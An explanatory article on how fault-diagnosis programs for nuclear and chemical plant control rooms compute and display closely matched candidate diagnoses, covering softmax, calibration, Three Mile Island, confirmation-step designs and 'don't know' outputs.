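# Showing control-room operators a diagnosis when two explanations are almost equally probable

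## How a diagnostic program arrives at 0.6 against 0.4

Operators in the control room of a nuclear or chemical plant watch instruments and alarms and step in when something departs from normal. Such a disturbance, called an abnormal event, might be a leaking tube, a failed pump or a valve that has drifted shut. The plant may still be running, but if nobody deals with the event, it can lead to a trip, the automatic shutdown of the reactor or process. Since at least the early 1990s, engineers have built programs that use plant data to identify the probable cause. Many of these programs assign a probability to each explanation, and early in an event the top two can be close, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Some designers fear that showing such close probabilities would confuse operators who have little time. How much this should worry them depends partly on what the numbers mean, and therefore on how the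 program produces them.

### From the alarm to the procedure

A control room has hundreds of alarms, each of which sounds when a measured quantity passes a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text, the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, sets out the usual routine for an unexpected alarm. The operator silences it, reports it to the unit supervisor, takes any immediate action, checks that no other alarm came in at the same time, and then works through the written response for that alarm, which includes checking other sensors for the same quantity to see whether the alarm is valid. When several alarms arrive together, the crew looks for a common cause, such as the loss of an electrical supply, and reports that instead of reading out each alarm. During a fast transient, the crew suspends the formal routine until the number of alarms is manageable.

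To deal with the cause, operators must choose the right abnormal operating procedure, the written instructions for one kind of abnormal event. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis*, count 82 such procedures, with 224 sub-procedures among them, for the APR-1400, a large pressurized water reactor. Each sub-procedure covers a different cause and has its own entry conditions, a list of symptoms and alarms that the crew compares with the state of the plant. The same plant has only seven emergency procedures for accidents in which the reactor has already tripped, and crews can pick one within a few minutes.

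Many abnormal events look alike at first. Pipes, pumps and tanks share the same water and steam, so faults in different places can push the same pressure or level in the same direction, and the readings that would distinguish them may take longer to change. Kim and colleagues report that their program once mistook a leak in a steam generator tube for a fault in the charging system. The leak drains water from the reactor's cooling circuit and the charging system pumps water into it, so both faults disturb the circuit's water balance.

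*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) places diagnosis after operators notice a deviation and before they plan a response. A crew that misdiagnoses the deviation may carry out the wrong procedure, even if it follows each step correctly.

### Three Mile Island and the procedures that followed

On March 28, 1979, the crew at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had no classifier, misdiagnosed an accident. The reactor tripped within seconds, so this was an emergency and not an abnormal event in the sense above, but the crew faced the same problem of reading symptoms.

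In the accident at Three Mile Island (TMI), water pumps stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the panel led the operators to assume that it had closed. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the light depended only on whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that works it, had power. About 100 alarms sounded within minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI. The operators then saw the water level rise in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the circuit under pressure, and concluded that the system had plenty of water. Less than five minutes into the accident, they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The valve stayed open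 for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted.

The level in the pressurizer could have been rising because too much water was going in, or because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer. Pressure was the better guide. It kept falling while the coolant temperature held constant, and the Commission judged that this combination should have alerted the crew to a loss of coolant. The pipe below the valve also reached 285°F, and one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. A direct measurement of the water level in the reactor vessel would have helped more than any of these, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel had no instrument for it.

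The industry responded by changing its emergency procedures. Older procedures covered a list of single initiating events, and the crew had to identify the event at the start. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommended procedures that let staff begin an appropriate response "without having to spend time diagnosing" the event. With these symptom-based procedures, a crew checks whether the plant is still performing its vital functions, above all cooling the core, and restores any that are failing, whatever the cause.

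This reduced the need for a diagnosis without removing it. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report from after the accident, raised the concern that different accidents with similar symptoms could still lead operators to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied crews from two nuclear plants, including both working shift crews and crews of plant staff. Across 38 simulator runs, the crews met situations that the procedures did not fully cover, such as a leak they had to find on their own, and handled them by working out what was happening. In each scenario, at least one crew, or roughly 10 percent, had trouble identifying the source of the problem. The scenarios were hard by design, so the figure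 is weak evidence about ordinary emergencies.

Abnormal operating procedures, at least those of the APR-1400, still follow the older pattern, in which operators must know the cause of a problem before they can find the right procedure. Diagnostic programs are meant to help them identify that cause.

### From plant data to a pair of scores

Most recent programs of this type are classifiers, which assign plant data to one of a fixed list of known events. Kim and colleagues' program takes in 2,829 plant parameters once a second for one minute, or about 170,000 numbers. A statistical step first compresses the parameters into 20 combined quantities, which preserve more than 99 percent of the information. A neural network suited to time series then processes the sequence. Engineers train the network on simulator runs with known faults, because real plants have too few records of abnormal events.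 They adjust it until its answers match those faults.

At the end of its calculation a network of this kind has one raw output for each event on its list, a number z that can be positive or negative. The usual way to turn these into something that looks like a set of probabilities is the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here p_i is the score of event i, and the sum runs over every event on the list. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. If there are only two events, A and B, dividing one score by the other leaves

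$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5, so the raw outputs differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 needs a difference of about 2.2, and 0.99 to 0.01 needs about 4.6. The scores depend only on this difference, so raw outputs of 5.41 and 5 give the same display as 0.41 and 0. The display therefore omits anything the overall level of the outputs might have indicated about how well either event fits.

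Two versions of the program by Kim and colleagues chose correctly in 98.3 and 99.2 percent of 1,978 simulator runs held out of training. The test was narrow. The program chose among only 19 of the plant's 82 abnormal procedures, every run began at full power, and simulated signals lack some of the noise of real ones. No operators took part.

### What new evidence does to the numbers

A split of 0.6 to 0.4 early in an event can change a good deal with the next reading. Suppose for now that the two scores are real probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a new observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under A than under B. The odds start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the new observation is three times as probable under A, they rise to 4.5, and the probability of A rises to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. If it is three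 times as probable under B, the odds fall to 0.5, and the probability of A falls to about 0.33. One moderately informative reading can therefore make A a clear favorite or make B the more probable explanation. Observations that are equally probable under both leave A at 0.6, however many arrive, which is why the rising water level at Three Mile Island could not by itself favor either explanation. The calculation also assumes that the reading is new information. A second gauge on the same pipe mostly repeats the first, and counting it in full would shift the odds too much.

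Bu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *A platform for causal knowledge representation and inference in industrial fault diagnosis*, recorded such a sequence on a simulator of the Ningde nuclear plant in China. Experts draw a graph of which faults cause which signals and assign a probability to each link. The program then works backward from the abnormal signals to the faults that could explain them all, without a neural network or softmax. The graph covered 24 faults in the part of the plant that turns steam into electricity.

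In the run that they describe in detail, the researchers made a condensate extraction pump fail at second 13. This is what the program put out:

| Time | New evidence | Leading candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Second 14 | Low pressure at the inlet of a heater | Condenser vacuum pump 61%, extraction pump 1 (the true fault) 36%, extraction pump 2 3% |
| Second 16 | Failure signal from extraction pump 3 | Extraction pump 1 54%, extraction pump 2 46% |
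| Second 17 | Further abnormal signals | Extraction pump 1 only |

The first result was almost exactly the 0.6 against 0.4 split that worried the designers, and the leading candidate was wrong. Sixteen faults could have caused the only signal available at that point. Two seconds later, the vacuum pump was off the list because it could not explain the new signal, and extraction pump 2 had risen from 3 percent to almost the same probability as the candidate then in the lead. Three seconds after the first abnormal signal, the diagnosis was no longer in doubt. An operator who acted on the first screen would have gone to the wrong machine, and reading only the top two lines would have meant missing extraction pump 2.

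The program eventually identified all 24 faults, but only 17 at the first inference. In six runs the true fault did not rank first at the start, and one turbine valve fault ranked first from the beginning but took twelve rounds of evidence to confirm. The test also favored the method, since it used one simulated run per fault and only faults that the experts had put in the graph. Still, the results are a reason to consider how long a close result is likely to last before deciding how to display it. The operator may never need to see a split that lasts three seconds, but hiding one is harder to defend if it persists while the trip margin time (the time left before a trip) runs down.

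### Why 0.6 may not mean 60 percent

The Bayesian arithmetic took the scores at face value. Softmax guarantees only that they add up to 1. For 0.6 to work as a probability the program must be calibrated: of all the diagnoses to which it gives 0.6, about 60 percent must be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

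where Ŷ is the event that the network names, Y the true one and P̂ the score of the named event. To test it, researchers sort predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it, is the expected calibration error.

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day, tested on images and documents, were more confident than they were accurate, while a small, older network was close to calibrated. They attribute the overconfidence to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce its training error by pushing the scores of those answers closer to 1, so its confidence keeps rising. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks can also be underconfident,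 or overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another, depending on their design and training. So a designer cannot assume that a displayed 0.6 is too high.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number, fitted on labeled examples not used to train the network. Dividing by 2 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.55 and 0.45. The order of the candidates never changes. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but they assumed that the fitting examples and later cases come from the same source. A program trained on a simulator and then used in a plant breaks that assumption. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), calibration error rose for all the image classifiers studied when the pictures differed from the training pictures,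 even after temperature scaling.

Close candidates raise two further difficulties. First, the condition above concerns only the top-ranked event, so a program could satisfy it and still give the runner-up a meaningless 0.4. Stricter measures check the score of every event. Second, when a classifier is right 99 percent of the time on its test runs, most of its top scores are likely to be near 1, and few test cases will fall around 0.6. A low average error can then hide a large error in that range. If a bin holds 20 cases and 12 are right, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40 and 80 percent. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues note that the field has no agreed threshold for calling a model calibrated, and they accept an average error below 10 percent for less critical tasks. An error of about 10 percentage points at 0.6 could mean that the two events are equally probable.

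### Three situations behind the same display

A program can be well calibrated on known events without showing why two scores are close. One possible reason is that two known events fit the data so far equally well, as in the Ningde run. In that case, the correct diagnosis is on the screen, and the sensible response is to wait for or seek an observation that would distinguish the two events.

The event may instead lie outside the training data. A classifier that covers 19 abnormal procedures cannot name any of the other 63, but its scores must still add up to 1, so it divides the total among wrong answers. It may produce 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 for a single wrong event. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in such cases. Waiting does not help, and a check that separates A from B may only make the crew more certain of a wrong answer. A sign that neither candidate fits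 would help, but softmax scores do not provide one. Some programs add a separate output for unknown events.

Cho and Lee list faulty sensors as a separate problem. A single false reading may pull the scores toward a rival explanation during a familiar event, or there may be no event at all. The remedy, as in the alarm routine, is to compare the reading with redundant instruments. The valve light at Three Mile Island is a similar case, although the light worked as designed. It showed whether the valve had power, but the crew thought it showed the valve's position.

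An operator who sees only 0.6 and 0.4 cannot tell which of these situations has arisen, and the three call for different actions.

### Accepting and rejecting the program's advice

In research on automated advice, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It leads to misuse when the machine is wrong but does no visible harm when the machine is right, so it can go unnoticed for a long time in a plant where the program is usually right.

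Two rates measure how well people tell good advice from bad. The hit rate is the share of right advice that they accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. If a calibrated program puts A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 in each of 100 events, and its leading candidate counts as its advice, the advice is right about 60 times. If operators accept it in 54 of those cases and reject it in 10 of the other 40, their hit rate is 90 percent and their correct rejection rate is 25 percent. If every rejection means choosing B, they choose the right event 64 times. Operators who always accept the advice have a hit rate of 100 percent and a correct rejection rate of zero, and they choose the right event 60 times.

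The display is identical in all 100 cases, so the four extra successes must come from something else. Operators who rejected the advice at random would do worse than those who always took it. A low number that only makes operators warier will raise the correct rejection rate but lower the hit rate. An experiment that reports only one of these rates therefore cannot show whether displaying close candidates helped.

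## A program that confirms its own diagnosis before showing it

If operators cannot tell which of two close candidates is right, a designer may prefer to have the program decide before it displays anything. Hyojin Kim and Jonghyun Kim, nuclear engineers at Chosun University in South Korea, built a classifier with a confirmation step, a second test that the leading candidate must pass before the program displays it. *Algorithm of Abnormal Event Diagnosis with the Identification of Unknown Events* (Kim and Kim, 2020), presented at a conference, describes the first version. A journal article with Awwal Mohammed Arigi followed in April 2021, according to the publication list at KAIST, Jonghyun Kim's current university. Hyojin Kim's master's thesis, *Development of Diagnostic and Prognostic Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant* (2022), describes the design and its tests at length.

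### The case for showing one answer

The work built on two earlier programs by the same group. In *An accident diagnosis algorithm using long short-term memory*, Yang and Kim (2018) trained a neural network on simulated runs of three accidents (a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and a broken main steam line). A softmax function turned the network's outputs into a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities. In *Identification of Abnormal Situations using Long Short-Term Memory*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to 20 abnormal events and reported 99.86 percent accuracy on 115 simulated test cases. Both programs left the operator to judge whether the top diagnosis was right.

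Kim and Kim objected that such a list "may impose another burden on operators", who then have to work out which diagnosis matches the plant. In the thesis, Kim gives the example of a program that assigns Event A a probability of 0.6 and Event B 0.4. Kim warns that operators might then make errors out of confusion and uncertainty, especially early in an abnormal event, when the probabilities may not yet be clearly distinct. Some events also call for a fast decision, and Kim concludes that the program should confirm its own result in this early period.

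This is an argument, and the warning about 0.6 and 0.4 has no citation. Neither the conference paper nor the thesis reports a test with operators, so neither shows that people do worse with two candidates on the screen than with one.

The designers still have a reasonable case for showing only one diagnosis. They count about 4,000 alarms and monitoring devices in a control room and more than 100 procedures for abnormal situations. A second diagnosis would give operators another set of entry conditions to check by hand, whereas a program can repeat its own check every second on every reading it receives. And if operators cannot tell which diagnosis is right before the reactor trips, showing both would leave them with a choice they have no basis for making.

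### From readings to a message

The program has four functions, which run in sequence.

**Scaling.** The designers chose 139 plant parameters from the abnormal operating procedures, including temperatures, pressures and the states of pumps and valves. The pressure in the pressurizer is about 158 kg/cm², while an alarm is simply on or off. Left as they are, the larger numbers would influence the network more, whether or not they matter more. The program therefore rescales each reading x to run from 0 to 1:

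$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum come from the simulated cases, with a margin of 10 percent at each end to allow for noise.

**The unknown-event test.** Before the program tries to name the event, it tests whether the readings resemble any event in its training data. It does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The first half, the encoder, reduces ten seconds of readings to a smaller set of numbers, z. More precisely, it produces a mean and a variance for each of these numbers, and the program draws z at random from the resulting distribution. The second half, the decoder, reconstructs the readings from z. Training adjusts both halves to minimize

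$$L = D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\ln p(x|z)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the encoder's distribution of z differs from a standard normal distribution, and including it makes the network less likely to memorize individual runs. The second term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The encoder and decoder both use long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that processes a sequence step by step and learns how much of the past to carry forward. After training, the network reconstructs familiar patterns well but unfamiliar ones poorly.

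The anomaly score measures how badly. For each reading, the decoder supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this distribution assigns to the actual reading. For a normal distribution that is

$$s = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The program combines these values across all the parameters. A reading far from its reconstruction raises the score.

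An event counts as unknown when its score exceeds a threshold. Kim sets the threshold by the three-sigma rule, at the mean of the training-data scores plus three standard deviations, which gave 0.923 for this first test. A perfect reconstruction with σ equal to 1 scores ½ ln 2π, or 0.919, and all the thresholds in the thesis lie between 0.920 and 0.934. This suggests that the score is averaged over the parameters and that σ is close to 1. If so, 0.923 corresponds to a typical reconstruction error of about 9 percent of a parameter's range.

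Kim associates the three-sigma rule with a limit of 0.27 percent, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Anomaly scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, because they come from squared errors and can have a long upper tail. Without the assumption of normality, the rule guarantees only that no more than 10 percent of the training scores lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

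If the score is above the threshold, the operator sees the message "Unknown event occurrence". Otherwise the data go on to the classifier.

The classifier, a separate LSTM network, takes the same ten seconds of readings and gives each event it was trained on a softmax score. The program passes the event with the highest score to the last function.

To confirm a diagnosis, the program uses a library of 16 autoencoders, one for each of the 15 known abnormal events and one for normal operation. The designers trained each network only on runs of its own condition. The program selects the network for the leading candidate, uses it to reconstruct the current readings, and compares the resulting anomaly score with that network's threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the program confirms the diagnosis. If it is above, the program tests the next most probable event on the classifier's list,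 and continues until a candidate passes.

If the classifier gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, A's network runs first. If A passes, the operator sees A. If A fails and B passes, the operator sees B, even though the classifier ranked it second. In Kim's worked example, the final message names one event, the continuous insertion of a control rod. The thesis gives no rule for when every candidate fails.

### What the simulator tests measured

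Kim simulated 558 cases of 20 abnormal scenarios, including instrument failures, component failures and leaks, on a compact simulator of a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor. Kim trained the networks on 409 cases from 15 of the scenarios and used the other 149 cases for verification. Of these, 100 came from the same 15 scenarios and 49 from the five scenarios not used in training. Kim added 5 percent random noise to imitate real signals.

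The classifier was 97.68 percent accurate, the unknown-event test 96.72 percent and the confirmation step 98.44 percent. Accuracy was measured per ten-second window of data, not per event. The program produces a new window every second, and the verification cases yielded 57,309 windows, 47,987 of them from trained events.

This way of counting matters for close candidates. The classifier can be right only about trained events, so its accuracy must refer to the 47,987 windows from those 100 cases, or about eight minutes of data per case. An error rate of 2.32 percent then averages about 11 seconds per case. The classifier could have been wrong for only the first 11 seconds of every event, or it could have missed two or three events from beginning to end. Kim and Kim wrote that the first version produced correct results for all the test cases. If the later version did too, its errors were short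 spells within events that it eventually got right. Some of those spells may well have come at the start, when Kim expects close probabilities. But the thesis doesn't report accuracy for the first seconds of an event or for windows in which the two leading scores were close.

The 96.72 percent for the unknown-event test should also be compared with a baseline. About 84 percent of the windows came from trained events, so a program that always answered "known" would score about 84 percent. The test made about 1,880 errors. It could have missed anywhere from none to a fifth of the untrained windows, depending on how many of those errors were untrained events accepted as known. The untrained events also had little variety, since 36 of the 49 cases were steam generator tube leaks.

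For the confirmation networks, Kim reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen window from the network's own event gets a lower anomaly score than a randomly chosen window from the comparison data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUCs of the 16 networks ranged from 0.934, for a pressurizer pressure channel that reads falsely low, to 0.999, for a dropped control rod.

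These values are high, but an average over many events can hide a failure on one. For example, a hypothetical network might separate its event perfectly from 13 of the other 14 abnormal events but be unable to tell it from the last. If the comparison data contained the 14 events in equal numbers, the AUC would be 13.5/14, or 0.964, in the middle of Kim's range. Some pairs of scenarios on the list could be hard to separate. A relief valve that opens and a safety valve that fails can both release steam from the pressurizer, and two of the leaks run into the same cooling-water system. An operator facing two close candidates needs to know how well the check separates those two, but the thesis reports no results by pair.

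The verification was also not entirely independent of the design. Kim states that 115 of the 149 verification cases were also used to set the thresholds for the unknown-event test and the confirmation step, leaving 34 that were not. The scaling limits came from all 558 cases. Kim also chose the classifier's structure by comparing 12 versions on the verification data. This probably made little difference, since the eight versions with windows of ten or fifteen seconds all scored between 97.4 and 97.7 percent.

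### How much a confirmation adds

What a confirmed diagnosis is worth depends on how often the check accepts the wrong candidate. The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose that A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4, that these are true probabilities, and that A's network accepts the readings 95 percent of the time when A is the true event. If it also accepts them half the time when the true event is B, Bayes' rule gives

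$$P(A \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.57}{0.77} \approx 0.74$$

So about one in four confirmed diagnoses of A would be wrong. If the network accepts B only 5 percent of the time, the denominator falls to 0.59 and the probability that a confirmed diagnosis of A is right rises to 97 percent, but the operator sees the same message in both cases.

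The return to the second candidate can be added to the calculation. Assume that B's network has the same error rates in reverse, and that for a given true event the two networks err independently. Out of 1,000 events that begin at 0.6 to 0.4, the program would then produce roughly these results:

| Outcome | Each check accepts the rival 50% of the time | Each check accepts the rival 5% of the time |
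|---|---|---|
| True A, displayed as A | 570 | 570 |
| True B, displayed as A | 200 | 20 |
| True B, displayed as B | 190 | 361 |
| True A, displayed as B | 15 | 2 |
| Neither confirmed | 25 | 47 |

An operator who always takes the leading candidate gets 600 diagnoses right. The program gets 760 right with the weak check and 931 with the strong one. On these assumptions, the designers are right that the program can do better than an operator who has only the two numbers.

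The weak check has another defect, which is that the program never runs B's network once A passes. In 475 of the 1,000 events, both networks would accept the readings. The two acceptances cancel out, so the probability of A is still exactly 0.6 (A is the true event in 285 of these and B in 190). In another 295 events, A's network would accept and B's would reject, and A is the true event in 97 percent of them. The program displays a confirmed A in all 770. Running both networks would separate the settled cases from the unsettled ones, and the library already contains B's network. Comparing the two anomaly scores with each other would also show which event fits better, whereas comparing each with its own threshold shows only whether that event fits well enough.

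Real gains may be smaller than these figures, because the classifier and the confirmation networks read the same data. Write x for the ten seconds of readings and c(x) for the result of the check, accepted or rejected. Since the check has no source of information about the plant other than x,

$$P(A \mid x,\, c(x)) = P(A \mid x)$$

If the classifier's 0.6 were already the correct probability given all the readings, the confirmation would leave it at 0.6, because the check would accept such readings equally often whether the true event was A or B. When the one reading that distinguishes A from B has not changed yet, a second network cannot tell them apart either. A second gauge, a sample or a report from someone at the pump could, because those add new evidence.

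A real classifier does not extract all the information in the readings, so the second network can still help. Its anomaly score measures how well an event fits the readings, which softmax scores do not show. The score can reveal that the leading candidate does not resemble the plant's behavior at all, including for some untrained events that the first test missed. The confirmation step is therefore better suited to detecting that A is a poor explanation than to choosing between A and B when both are good, but Kim's example of 0.6 and 0.4 most naturally describes a choice between two good explanations.

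The single message also leaves out information that an operator might have used. Operators may know that a technician is working on a particular pump, or may have heard something from a colleague in the turbine hall, and none of this is among the 139 parameters. They could connect that knowledge to B if the screen showed both diagnoses, but when it shows only a confirmed A, they have to think of B unprompted. The simulator runs could not show how often operators have such knowledge in time to use it.

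### Checks that use something else

Later designs also run a second test, but on different evidence. Geunhee Kim and colleagues, at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), check how steady the scores are over time. Their program for the APR-1400 first selects an abnormal procedure and then one of its sub-procedures. If the first choice is wrong, every sub-procedure it can select is also wrong, and the scores tend to waver. The program checks for a low average after 30 seconds, a drop of more than 0.1 within the minute, or a very low minimum. If it finds an inconsistent pattern, it excludes the first procedure and tries the second-best one, similar to the Chosun program.

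This check uses how scores change over time, which a single ten-second window largely misses, but it needs a minute of data. The researchers excluded simulated cases in which the reactor tripped within that minute. The wait may be acceptable for an event that leaves several minutes before a trip, but the check would not help in the first seconds, when Kim wanted a confirmed answer.

Another UNIST program examines the inputs behind a diagnosis. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers and scores how much each input contributed to it. They assume that correct diagnoses of the same event rest on a consistent set of inputs and that wrong ones do not. A second classifier learns these patterns. For examples of wrong diagnoses, Shin and Lee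 train it on the relevance scores for the network's second-best diagnosis.

They tested the program on 15 abnormal events from a simulator, with more noise than in training, and the diagnostic network was right in only 85.76 percent of the samples. The check accepted 96.85 percent of the correct diagnoses and 11.94 percent of the wrong ones, or 687 of 5,755. About 98 percent of the accepted diagnoses were right. If these measured rates, rather than the invented ones, applied to a split of 0.6 to 0.4, an accepted A would have a probability of about 92 percent. They may not apply there, since the 5,755 errors presumably include many that were easier to detect than a confusion between two very similar events. About 18 percent of the diagnoses that the check marked as untrustworthy were correct.

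Shin, Bae and Lee developed the method further in *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (2025) and detected about 80 percent of misdiagnoses. They describe it as an independent verification mechanism that reduces operator confusion. But the relevance scores come from the diagnostic network itself, so the check is no more independent of the plant data than Kim's. The evidence comes from simulator data, and the number of detected errors does not measure operator confusion.

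A second program may not improve the diagnosis, even if it reads the data differently. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Donghwan Kim (2026) gave seven large language models summaries of 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, each with one of six possible diagnoses. Alone, the models were right 64.67 percent of the time. A conventional statistical classifier, chosen partly because it made enough errors for the comparison to be informative, was right 83.33 percent of the time. When the models also received the classifier's diagnosis, they were right 77.43 percent of the time, still less often than the classifier alone.

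At least one of the two sources was right in 92.76 percent of cases, so choosing perfectly between them would have beaten both. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the model alone was wrong, and the model failed to adopt the correction in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the model alone was right and the classifier wrong, it adopted the error only 15 times. Most of the loss thus came from the model not using correct advice, the machine equivalent of disuse. A program with a confirmation step therefore also has to be compared with the better of its parts. Kim's thesis reports the accuracy of the classifier and of the confirmation step separately, but not how often the event finally displayed was right, or whether returning to the next candidate corrected more diagnoses than it made wrong.

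The Chosun group later returned to showing several candidates. *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, including Hyojin Kim and Jonghyun Kim, 2023) describes a prototype called AIDAA. Its diagnosis display lists candidate procedures, each with a confidence level and the number of entry conditions the plant currently meets. An operator can open another window to see which parameters contributed to a suggestion. The designers based these features on an analysis of operators' tasks and on human-factors guidelines, including those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which call for a support system to show its reasoning.

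*OperAItor* (November 2026) describes a chemical-process program that takes a similar approach. In its diagnosis stage, a language model can rank faults from a fixed catalogue and list the evidence for and against each, along with checks an operator could make to tell them apart. Operators can use these checks when the result is close, but they then have to make the comparison that Kim wanted the program to make. Choi and colleagues expect AIDAA to reduce workload and human error, but they report no trial with operators.

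## Programs that answer "don't know" or "A or B"

A program can decline to classify the readings and display "don't know", or it can display every event that is still plausible, such as "A or B". Both are alternatives to the confirmation step, which still names one event but is meant to make that diagnosis more reliable. Since the 1990s, nuclear engineers have worked on programs that can answer "don't know", mostly because some events are missing from the training data. A list of plausible events with a stated error rate is called a prediction set. In most experiments with prediction sets, people labeled photographs and short texts online.

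### Refusing to classify

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks* that a classifier should answer "don't know" when a transient (a disturbance that moves the plant away from steady operation) lies outside its accumulated knowledge. To do this, it needs a proximity measure, which shows how close the new readings are to the training examples. The most popular networks of the time lacked one, so the researchers used a probabilistic neural network, which has one.

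In its standard form, such a network stores the training examples and places a bell-shaped curve around each one. If event k has n_k stored examples x_i, the fit of new readings x to that event is

$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the double bars denote distance and σ sets how quickly the curve falls away. The fit approaches 1 when the readings lie close to all the examples and 0 when they are far from all of them. If no event reaches a minimum fit, the answer is "don't know".

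If events A and B have fits of 0.6 and 0.4 in one case and 0.0006 and 0.0004 in another, scaling the fits to add up to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases. The two cases are easy to tell apart before scaling, because the readings resemble both events in the first case and neither in the second.

Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the network on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a 436-megawatt reactor in California. To make the diagnosis more accurate and consistent, they combined the network's successive answers during a transient, a technique they called evidence accumulation. They suggested that the proximity measure could also be used to explain a diagnosis, by showing which stored cases the readings resemble.

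Kim, Aljundi and Bartlett (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Fault-Diagnosis Using Artificial Neural Networks*, used two networks for San Onofre. The first took 33 readings from a single instant and named one of ten transients. The second predicted the first network's error from the readings and their distance to the nearest training pattern. To collect examples of these errors, the researchers left out one training pattern at a time, trained the first network on the rest and tested it on the missing pattern. They counted a diagnosis as assured if its predicted error was below 0.1, a limit they chose arbitrarily.

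The first network identified all ten transients. Six diagnoses were assured immediately and a seventh after one second. The diagnosis of a broken main steam line took another 31 seconds to become assured, and that of a case resembling Three Mile Island, with a pressurizer safety valve stuck open and emergency injection blocked, took another 63. The last diagnosis, a turbine trip from 50 percent power, was correct after one second but never became assured, because all the other runs had started at full power. If a display had hidden every unassured diagnosis, the crew would never have seen the turbine trip diagnosis and would have waited about a minute for the one resembling Three Mile Island.

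The training patterns came from the same ten runs, so these results do not show how the second network would handle an event it was not trained on. *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation*, a later article from the same line of work, describes a broader test on 33 scenarios from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with varying severity and noise. In this version, the second network also received the first network's outputs, and its error estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

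### When "unknown" is the wrong message

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of medical uses, distinguishes vacuity (a lack of evidence for a prediction) from dissonance (conflicting evidence). An event missing from the training data causes vacuity. When two known events fit equally well, there is evidence for both, so an answer of "unknown" is misleading. The crew would not learn that one of two procedures probably applies, which is the program's most useful result, and might search dozens of others.

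In *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, Attieh, Gribok and colleagues trained eight networks, one for each of eight accidents, on data from the simulator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The networks could not tell whether coolant was being lost from the hot leg, the pipe that carries water out of the reactor, or the cold leg, which brings it back. The researchers examined all 350 recorded signals and found them very similar in the two accidents, so they merged the two into one label, "loss of coolant accident".

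They had also proposed announcing an event only when the output of that event's network came very close to the target value, and otherwise answering "don't know". If they had kept separate labels for the two accidents, each network would have been trained on nearly identical readings with a target of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and its output would probably have settled near 0.5. The program would then have announced neither accident, and the crew would have read "don't know" during an obvious loss of coolant. The merged label avoids this and is enough if both accidents call for the same response, but the crew needs to see both names if the responses differ.

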